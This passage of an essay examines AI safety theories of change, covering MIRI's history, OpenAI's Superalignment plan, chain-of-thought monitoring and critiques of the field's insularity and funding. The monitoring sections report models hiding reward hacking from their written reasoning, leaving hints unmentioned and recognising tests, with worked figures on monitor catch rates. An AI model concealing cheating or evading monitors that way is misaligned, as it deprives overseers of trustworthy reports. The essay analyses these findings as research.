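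Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It still made a grant partly because it distrusted its own verdict on MIRI's work, since few people were clearly qualified to judge it. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth before almost anyone else.

In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable. Its executive director, Nate Soares, had predicted most of them. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts he made before seeing any reviews. He gave one paper a 20 per cent chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers, and another an 8 per cent chance. He thought the two were interesting mainly as a pair. One described a way to assign probabilities that respects the logical relations between statements,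 and the other described a way that picks up statistical patterns. The simplest versions of these methods conflicted, and trying to reconcile them led MIRI to a more general method, logical induction.

MIRI had also warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, their verdict was weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers would be unimpressed with probability 0.8 if the research was going well and 0.95 if it was not. Someone who began with even odds should then lower their estimate of the chance that it was going well from 50 to only 46 per cent. However, Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative for assessing the research beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

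Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs that could not be settled by better theorems. He thought that aligning an advanced AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Open Philanthropy's advisers seemed to doubt both.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless funded the institute again sooner than it had planned. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The review was new evidence about the quality of the mathematics, but it did little to answer the worry about deep learning, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

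#### Research that outsiders could not see

Shortly before Open Philanthropy announced its decision, MIRI (2016) said it would divide its time between the mathematical agenda and a new one on machine learning. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed.

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described MIRI's plan to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by making many small corrections to it. The alternative would be easier to understand and align from the start. This plan was bolder than moving closer to other developers' methods, as a group with less time might have done. Researchers would write software to test their intuitions, so good engineers could speed up work that had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

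The purpose was still what Soares called "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In his example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about adding eight to infinity, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimisation" and "alignment", and to pass the results on to whoever built AGI.

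It also stopped publishing most of its research by default. Soares feared that some insights would speed up dangerous AI, and he couldn't tell in advance which ones. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, makes programs more reliable but not faster, so sharing an insight like that does no harm. But an insight like probability theory could speed up dangerous AI, because probability theory was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Staff had also found that they thought more freely in private, and that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people.

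Soares expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors that the work was worth supporting. The loss of criticism mattered most for the theory of change. In 2016 outsiders had at least read the papers, even if they were poorly placed to judge them. After 2018, the main check on the new research was the judgement of the people doing it. Soares said MIRI had views about which early achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list those achievements. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

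#### The verdict of 2020

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* said the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

In 1967, Suchman distinguished implementation failure from theory failure. MIRI could not tell which it had suffered, so it split its efforts. Some staff tried to rescue the research, others looked for something new, and some left.

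A shortage of money did not cause MIRI's change of direction. MIRI had received about $6.4 million from donors that year and was due to receive another award of $563,000. It chose not to hold a fundraiser until its plans were more solid. The pandemic forced staff to move, but many researchers said that living and working together in quieter places had sped up the research. MIRI credited this arrangement with more frequent changes of direction, including this one.

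The main evidence against MIRI's 2017 research was its slow pace. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, so a group that was moving too slowly should give up and try something else. In 2014, MIRI had expected its work to help on any timescale, but it gave up the 2017 research partly because the timescale looked too short.

MIRI based the change on evidence, but no one outside MIRI has seen most of it. Someone who now wants to build an alternative to gradient descent cannot learn from public sources which approaches MIRI tried or where they failed.

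#### Asking governments to stop

After several years of looking for another plan, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time, until the world found a realistic way forward.

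*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba argues that nothing less will keep a misaligned AI from destroying humanity. This objective meets Anderson's strict standard of necessity, but partial success earns no credit. For example, a law that delayed the most dangerous systems by three years would count for little unless it led to a shutdown.

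MIRI set up a communications team and a Technical Governance Team. When Roko (2024) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI was doing, one of its communications staff replied that it still did some alignment research, though much less than before. A shortage of money was again not the reason for the change. At the end of the year, MIRI had just over two years of reserves and called off a planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024).

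The evidence for the new theory was mixed. MIRI's failure was good evidence against its own approach, but much weaker evidence against the dozens of other agendas in the field. MIRI was pessimistic about most of those too, for reasons that many other researchers reject. Events in 2023 gave some support to the new hope for agreements. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. But a government would have to give up a great deal in a shutdown, whereas it gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration.

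MIRI began 2026 with the same aim. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement. By autumn 2026 no major power had agreed to a shutdown. But outsiders can observe the early steps of this theory, which they could not do with the research of 2018. They can see whether legislators repeat MIRI's arguments, whether governments begin to negotiate limits, and whether those governments build the means to verify compliance.

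### AI that does alignment research

MIRI had looked for problems that nobody could safely delegate to machines. OpenAI made delegation its main plan.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

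OpenAI had published the main assumption a year earlier, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). The post argued that people can evaluate alignment research much more easily than they can produce it, so they could increasingly leave the work to AI and review the results. It also acknowledged that this could fail, because the weakest model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use if nobody had aligned it properly.

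#### Why the team ended

The plan broke down in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved their team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received the 20 per cent of computing power it had been promised.

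By then it had tested a small part of the theory. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues used a model of about GPT-2's ability to supervise GPT-4, to stand in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. On a range of language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The results were encouraging on some tasks but did not settle whether the theory was right.

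OpenAI therefore dropped the plan for reasons other than evidence against it. In Suchman's terms this was an implementation failure, since the company never fully carried out the programme it had announced. The plan's four-year period does not end until July 2027.

#### The idea returns

Leike took up similar research at Anthropic, and by 2026 automated research was central to the laboratories' plans. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets cover AI research in general, so Ngo's worry about Resolution applies to them too.

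There is little direct evidence on alignment. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated researchers working on ten alignment failures. This is closer to the job Superalignment had in mind than a test of general coding ability would be, and ten problems are better evidence than one. But the failures were already known, so a researcher could measure whether the model still misbehaved after a change, although such measurements can mislead, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests. In much of alignment research, the hard part is working out what could go wrong in a system that nobody has built. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the models that would do the work.

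Kirgis and colleagues looked at more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have already learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

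Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the two studies are compatible, because AI agents may be useful for fixing a defined fault but poor at deciding what a set of experiments shows. That would seriously limit the original plan, which also needed the automated researcher to do the difficult thinking.

#### Checking the work

Even if the agent had good judgement, the objection would remain that people most want to delegate the work they find hardest to check. Anyone can run code to see whether it crashes, but there is no such test for an argument that a training method will remain safe in much more capable systems.

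Suppose, to use invented numbers, that automated researchers submit 1,000 results and 10 per cent are seriously flawed. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the flaws, about 1 per cent of the results they accept are bad. If the results are conceptual and reviewers catch only 30 per cent, about 7 per cent of the accepted results are bad, and later research will build on them. The problem gets worse if the developer trains the system on its reviewers' approval, because the system will then learn to produce the kind of flaw they miss.

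Checking also limits how much delegation to AI can speed up work. If a person needs a quarter as long to review a result as to produce it, delegation can make that person at most four times as productive, however fast the AI works. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's data.

Supporters reply that other AI systems can help with the checking. The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues develops this reply in detail, and its empty evidence boxes reflect how much remains uncertain. Soares and Fallenstein made the underlying point in 2014 that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before people understand exactly what the task is. OpenAI's 2022 assumption that evaluation is easier has not clearly failed, but it is most doubtful for the problems where the plan most depends on it.

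### Reading models' written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring was a more modest plan from the start. Models that reason in writing became common in late 2024, and people noticed that the text sometimes revealed an intention to cheat.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from competing companies, universities and government published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Its subtitle called monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity". The paper gave two reasons to expect some success. First, on hard enough tasks, current models have to use the written text as working memory, because they can do only a limited number of sequential steps before writing the next word. Second, models often tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

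The paper also listed ways in which developers could destroy the opportunity:

- They might train models mainly on whether the final answer is right, which gives the reasoning no incentive to remain readable.
- They might reward reasoning that looks good, and so teach models to write harmless-looking text.
- They might train the final answers to please people, with side effects on the reasoning that comes before.
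- They might adopt new designs in which models reason without writing words at all.

#### The assumption under strain

Researchers at Anthropic had already found warning signs when they put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The questions did not require long reasoning, so the result is mainly evidence against relying on models' tendency to think aloud when they don't have to. It provides little evidence about tasks that models can do only by thinking aloud.

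Before the joint paper appeared, OpenAI had tested penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks without mentioning it. This confirmed one of the dangers on the list, and it supports the advice of Shah and colleagues to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its models had declined. A company has little commercial reason to announce this, so the report deserves more weight than a similar claim of success would. METR also found that a little extra training helps models control how they write their reasoning, which supports the same conclusion.

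Outsiders can't easily check how far the decline has gone, because some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. This leaves the developers best placed to detect the problem, even though their own training decisions may cause it.

#### A weaker layer of defence

In response to evidence, the theory has changed from a hope that monitoring might catch most harmful plans to a more cautious view of monitoring as one layer of protection that may be weakening. The joint paper had asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. OpenAI's report meets the request to publish. Acting on a bad result is harder, and the joint paper did not set a level of monitorability below which developers should stop relying on the method.

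Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches 90 per cent of harmful plans, and a second monitor that watches only actions catches half of the rest, so that 5 per cent get through. If the reasoning monitor's rate falls to 60 per cent, 20 per cent get through, four times as many. A safety case that relied on the old rate would need a new argument, even though the monitoring software had not changed.

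### Which assumptions were on paper

Written assumptions helped most when somebody could also measure them.

| Plan | Assumption under strain | Written down beforehand? | Main source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's mathematics | Theory can arrive in time to shape the first advanced AI | Only partly; MIRI expected the work to help on any timescale | Slow progress, for reasons MIRI could not identify |
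| Superalignment | OpenAI will keep supplying computing power and support | As a public pledge, with no published fallback | Company priorities and the loss of its leaders |
| Automated alignment research in general | People can check the work more easily than they can do it | Yes, in 2022 | Unresolved, and most doubtful for conceptual work |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Training leaves the reasoning readable | Yes, in 2025, with a list of likely causes of failure | The assumption itself is weakening |

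The case for reading models' reasoning changed in the most orderly way, because researchers had said what would undermine it and a developer then measured the decline. DeepMind's interpretability team also had evidence to judge by once it compared sparse autoencoders with a simple alternative. MIRI explained its reasons at length but published no test that its 2017 research could fail, so its leaders ended that research on their own judgement. MIRI's later move to policy would pass Lakatos's test only if the new theory made a prediction, such as a date by which governments would begin to negotiate limits.

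Competition affected all three histories, although it was never the official reason for a change. Other developers' progress shortened the time MIRI thought it had. Products competed with Superalignment for computing power. Companies that train models to solve harder problems may unintentionally make the models' reasoning less readable.

This makes it difficult to separate a bad theory from bad luck with money or staff. Within OpenAI, the missing computing power was an implementation failure, and a new team with full support could reasonably try again. For an outsider deciding whether to rely on such a plan, the shortage was closer to a theory failure. The plan assumed that a company in a race would set aside a fifth of a scarce resource for work that would earn it nothing soon, and anyone could have questioned that assumption in July 2023. OpenAI could have made it testable by publishing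 the team's share of computing power quarterly, which would have revealed a shortfall long before the team's leaders resigned.

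## What is lost when a small group of experts writes the theory

A few people at MIRI wrote the theory behind its 2017 research and also decided when to give it up. At OpenAI, executives controlled the computing power that the Superalignment plan needed. Most of the people these plans were meant to protect had never heard of them. Critics argue that a small group is more likely to get the theory wrong, and that the rest of the world should have a say even if the group gets it right.

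### The epistemic argument

The first argument is about truth, and it has four premises:

1. People who share training, reading, friends and funders tend to make the same mistakes.
2. Such people write most theories of change in AI safety.
3. Nobody can observe the final outcome, so events may not reveal a shared mistake until it is too late.
4. People outside the group know things that would expose some of these mistakes.

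If all four are true, the group's theories are more likely to be false than theories written with outside help.

A standard formula shows why shared mistakes matter so much. If each of *n* advisers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average judgement is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With a correlation of 0.6, the average of 100 advisers has a variance of about 0.60σ². The average of ten advisers with a correlation of 0.1 has a much lower variance, 0.19σ². Recruiting more people from the same background barely helps, because the first term in the brackets doesn't depend on the group's size.

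The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because outsiders may know less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median specialist put it at 3 per cent. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025, so both groups had forecast badly, and the superforecasters had done worse.

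A narrow group can also protect a good idea that most experts would reject. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A more representative group of computer scientists would probably have dropped the subject in 2005.

Outside opinions improve an estimate only if they are given the right weight. Suppose the insiders' average has an error variance of 0.6, and an outsider's independent judgement has a variance of 4. Giving the outsider half the weight would raise the combined variance to 1.15, but a weight of 13 per cent would lower it to 0.52. The epistemic argument for including outsiders is stronger when they supply a fact that the experts can check, because then nobody has to decide how much weight their general opinion deserves.

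### The legitimacy argument

The second argument would stand even if every link in the experts' theory held:

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that expose them to serious risks or costs.
2. Once developers or governments act on a theory of change, it helps to determine which risks they reduce, how far, and at whose expense.
3. The people who write these theories answer to employers and funders, and hardly at all to those who bear the risks and costs.

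A developer that spends its safety budget on the deception detector, for example, has less to spend on finding out whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others. A warning from the detector might also delay a system that would have helped people with a disability. Experts can estimate the size of these effects, but they can't determine from expertise alone how much of one to accept in exchange for another.

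The best objection is that research isn't government, and scientists do not normally need public permission to study a danger. Safety researchers did not create the risk, and waiting for a worldwide consultation would leave everyone exposed. This is convincing for a group that publishes a paper on detectors. But people have a stronger claim to a say as a theory gets closer to being imposed on them, so the objection is much less convincing for a company that decides what chance of disaster is low enough for a release, or for advisers who want a law that would close small AI companies.

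The two arguments also call for different remedies. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could give the public a voice and still miss the theory's technical errors. To correct one of those errors, it could be enough to consult one nurse with relevant experience, who need not represent anyone.

### How narrow is the group?

What is lost depends on who counts as working on AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad definition, which covers harmful consequences of AI in general, with the "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find that even sources that begin with the broad definition often shift towards the narrow one. Under the broad definition, the field includes thousands of people who study biased hiring software or wrongful arrests, though most of them call their subject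 AI ethics.

#### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. The two pure groups were almost the same size, at 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers were mixed.

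They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one community. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half.

The 83.1 per cent figure seems to make the divide look cleaner than it is, because 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. At those rates, for every collaboration that crosses the divide there are about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, stay within a group. This calculation assumes only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the authors with mixed records or to have assigned each of them to a side.

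Roytburg and Miller also infer that contact between the two communities depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and would exist without the divide. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

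The study shows that safety researchers seldom write papers with the people who study AI's present harms. It doesn't show that only a few people write theories of change. It counted more than 9,600 authors with purely safety-related papers, many of whom have probably never written one. It also left out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the planning in AI safety appears.

#### A shared culture

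Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study a group closer to the people who do the planning. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and the study of existential risk. They examined four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models because of what she has read, and spends her spare time on the forums' safety research.

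In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that most of the community's members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books. But she said that her team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which funded projects favoured by effective altruists. A search that starts there will tend to find effective altruists. Her team's study describes how the community holds together and does not test whether its beliefs are false. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as evidence of a risk of "monoculture", and proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to challenge their claims.

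#### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the main grantmaker for work on extreme AI risks soon after it started its programme. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* reports that it had given $330 million by 2023. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024. Neither source gives the funder's share of all spending. AI companies now also pay for a great deal of safety research, which widens the sources of money without making researchers more independent of the industry.

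The same circle of donors also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. The outside reviewers have ties to these donors too. METR, which examined Anthropic's risk reports, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from frontier AI companies. A reviewer can therefore be independent of a company and still share most of its background assumptions. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, and its findings on Anthropic were unwelcome.

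A dominant funder's theory of change can have far-reaching effects. Open Philanthropy once granted OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI, while defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy more influence over the company's approach to safety. The legitimacy argument applies whichever side is right about the grant's effects, because a handful of people took the risk on everyone else's behalf.

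Members of the community defend some of this closeness as efficient. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. People who already know each other can also share results and hire without long checks. But fewer strangers read the work before others build on it.

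### How far insiders disagree

Members of a narrow group can still disagree. McLean (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI. He asked each expert which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

| Question | One view | Opposing view |
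|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models? | 7 said roughly yes | 4 said roughly no |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a likely route to disaster? | 7 agreed to some degree | 2 explicitly disagreed |
| Is reverse-engineering neural networks among the best research directions? | 6 chose it | 2 spoke against it |
| Should people campaign for regulation? | 7 stressed it | 2 were unenthusiastic |
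| Is campaigning for a pause a mistake? | 3 said yes | 1 supported a pause |

These are minimum numbers, since McLean did not put every topic to every expert.

The reasons varied as much as the choices. Evan Hubinger thought that only interpretability could robustly rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra saw little progress on interpretability and doubted there was time to wait for a breakthrough, so she wanted relatively more effort to go into testing models from the outside. She thought such testing might provide up to 85 per cent of what is needed. Nora Belrose put the chance of AI takeover at about 1 per cent and was more worried about permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at about 5 per cent. Her preferred remedy was to spread open-source AI, which some other respondents would consider dangerous. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that cannot follow social rules would destroy the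 trust that banks and courts depend on. A few respondents disliked the project itself because they thought the field already spends too much time on theories of impact.

The interviews are good evidence that people in AI safety don't all follow one plan, but weaker evidence that they don't share blind spots. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone he asked took AI seriously as an existential risk. People who share that premise can disagree about how to reduce the risk without questioning the premise itself. Eight interviewees called their own community too insular, and nine thought it relied too much on abstract arguments.

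#### Hendrycks on deference

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and co-author of the X-risk checklist, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Transformer reports that he attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. By this account, newcomers took up the approach because people they admired favored it, funders backed it too, and it stayed dominant longer than its results justified.

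Four of McLean's experts said that too many people in the field do not think for themselves. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship", and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without noticing it.

But there are other explanations for interpretability's popularity. A student can do useful experiments on a small model with little computing power, and many researchers enjoy the puzzle. The experts who favoured it gave McLean reasons that do not depend on anyone's authority, such as auditing models for deception before release. Criticism also reached researchers. Segerie's attack was widely read, and Google DeepMind's team gave up its most ambitious goal after its own disappointing results. Hendrycks is not neutral either, because he has helped develop a rival method that studies a model's overall patterns of activity without taking its mechanisms apart.

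One could test whether the field runs on deference by looking at when people lose interest in an approach. Losing interest when admired researchers lose enthusiasm, rather than when results disappoint, would suggest deference. At DeepMind both happened at almost the same time, so that episode cannot settle the question.

### Evidence from other fields

Medical researchers have measured the gap between the treatments they study and those that patients, carers and clinicians want studied. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings these groups together in partnerships to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments named in the priorities of 14 of these partnerships with the treatments in registered trials. Drugs, vaccines and other biological products made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the priorities,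 37 per cent of those in trials without commercial sponsors, and 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. The partnerships more often asked about treatments such as psychological therapy, physical therapy and education.

Tallon, Chard and Dieppe found a similar pattern in their 2000 study of knee osteoarthritis. More than 80 per cent of the randomised trials tested drugs, but only 9 per cent of the patients surveyed wanted more research on drugs. Many gave priority to research on knee replacement or on education and advice.

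The non-commercial trials in Crowe's study are the most useful comparison for AI. Drug companies need something to sell, which probably explains much of the 86 per cent, but researchers without commercial sponsors still tested drugs twice as often as the partnerships asked about them. These researchers may have chosen questions that suited the methods they knew, since it is easier to test a pill against a placebo than to run a trial of an exercise class. AI safety researchers could have the same bias towards problems with a benchmark, and many of them also work for companies that have something to sell.

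Neither study shows that patients were right and researchers wrong. The partnerships look for unanswered questions, so they leave out questions about drugs that existing trials have settled. Clinicians also took part, so Crowe's comparison doesn't separate laypeople from experts. Most importantly, patients live with their illness every day, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The studies therefore apply fairly well to AI systems already in use and to the side effects of safety measures, but they are of little use for judging which catastrophe is most likely.

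#### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The British sociologist Brian Wynne documented a case in which outsiders knew facts that the experts needed. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and official scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks. They assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay soils do. But the upland soil was acid peat, and plants there kept taking the caesium up again. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

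The farmers criticized both the advice and the experiments. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the less contaminated valley pasture, but the farmers knew that valley grass was scarce and that overgrazing would damage it for later seasons. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiments without acknowledging that the farmers had been right.

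The scientists' biggest mistake was about the chemistry of caesium in peat. Other soil scientists could have corrected it, but the farmers did not know that chemistry. They did know how an official plan would affect the sheep, the land and the farming year, because they had watched the same hills for decades.

The equivalent people in AI are those who work around deployed systems, such as hospital staff who use a diagnostic tool or the engineers who respond to its alarms at night. They can say whether a safety procedure will work on an ordinary day. But nobody has decades of experience with AI that is more capable than people, so the Cumbrian case is no reason to consult outsiders about how such a system would behave.

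#### Apes and scheming models

Another case suggests that a small group can sometimes correct itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. In both fields, a small, close-knit group wanted to find something remarkable and relied heavily on striking anecdotes. In 1979, Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the ape projects, examined his video recordings more strictly and concluded that his chimpanzee Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers. Better controls can therefore fix some shared mistakes without outsiders, but they help less when the group has chosen the wrong question.

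### Cremer and Kemp: whose idea of catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise their field's choice of question. They argue that the field's most influential framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", rests on three beliefs that few people share: transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transform themselves; total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total wellbeing; and strong longtermism, which holds that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most.

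These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. One common definition of an existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A peaceful world that chose never to develop advanced technology could then count as a catastrophe, although many people would be happy to live in it. Cremer and Kemp also fear that people who see an almost infinite future at stake could justify extreme measures, such as mass surveillance. They propose separating the study of how extinction might happen from the ethics of why it would be bad, recruiting a wider range of scholars, and making policy recommendations subject to democratic decisions. They argue both that the narrow framework produces poor analysis and that a tiny minority has no right to choose risks for everyone.

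One reply is that the practical conclusions do not depend on the unusual ethics. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only benefits to people alive today, already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that longtermists should ask democratic governments for no more than this. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon strengthen the reply, because someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 can be worried without considering the far future. A second reply is that voters may neglect people not yet born, who are the largest affected group, so a more democratic process could treat them worse.

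The first reply answers the criticism about ethics better than the criticism about definitions. Two people can both want to prevent extinction but disagree about whether to slow AI for 50 years if only one considers a long delay a serious loss.

When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, they also wrote that some senior scholars had warned that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding. This is hard to check because they named nobody. Funders have since paid for some kinds of criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved its estimate of the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, given AGI by 2070, from 15 per cent to below 7 or above 35. The fund collapsed with FTX soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and received 135 entries. It also paid $75,000 for the report on the forecasting tournament in which superforecasters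 gave low odds of disaster (Schukraft 2023).

These prizes count against the claim that funders want only agreement. But the funders chose the winners, and both contests asked about dates and probabilities, so someone who thought the fund was worried about the wrong kind of harm would have had nothing to enter.

### Lazar and Nelson: safety for whom?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, took up that complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They observed that large companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. Governments were also following the AI safety field's lead. Lazar and Nelson judged the field's mainly technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and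 institutions that use it. An AI that perfectly follows its owner's wishes can still do great harm if the owner has too much power. Technical work on alignment also cannot settle whether anyone should build the system.

Technical researchers can accept all of this and still object that fair institutions are little help with a system nobody can control. Casper's proposal faces the same objection. Some researchers also find the recommendations hard to use, because an engineer may not be able to tell from a demand for justice what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument".

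Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this claim in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about them, but remained at least as concerned about immediate harms. The experiments covered only public attention. Money and researchers' time are more limited, so devoting them to one problem does leave less for another.

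The field has done much more work on policy and on testing systems since 2023. Yet *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique centred on anti-Black racism, still finds that leading AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with communities. This complaint is hard to resolve with better engineering, because a company that sets the level of risk at which it will stop also sets the level that everyone else must live with.

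### Where outsiders know more

Both arguments are easier to apply when a research group goes through its theory one link at a time. For the deception detector, outsiders have useful knowledge about some links but little about others.

| Part of the theory | Who may know something the researchers do not | What they may know |
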